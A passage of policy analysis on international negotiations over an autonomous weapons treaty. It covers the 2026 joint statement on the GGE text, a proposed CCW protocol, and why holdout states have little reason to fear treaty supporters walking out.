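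Governments have been more careful. In September 2026, 47 countries endorsed a joint statement that described the GGE's text as a basis for negotiations "within the CCW". The seven countries that led the push for a treaty also proposed a CCW protocol, to be drafted during 25 days of talks in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Belgium, one of the seven, warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. None of these statements commits a government to negotiate elsewhere if the new mandate fails.

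Supporters have faced this decision before. Human Rights Watch (2021) told CCW members that they had to either adopt a mandate to negotiate a protocol or leave and negotiate elsewhere. They did neither, and spent the next five years in the GGE. Russia and the United States therefore have little reason to fear a walkout unless particular governments offer to host separate talks and set a date.

The regional groups that have called for a treaty are the most likely to join one, because many of their members want binding rules and have few autonomous weapons to give up. Countries outside the CCW have even less reason to wait. The Guardian reported that Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair on the final day of the Review Conference to protest the exclusion of several non-members from its negotiations.
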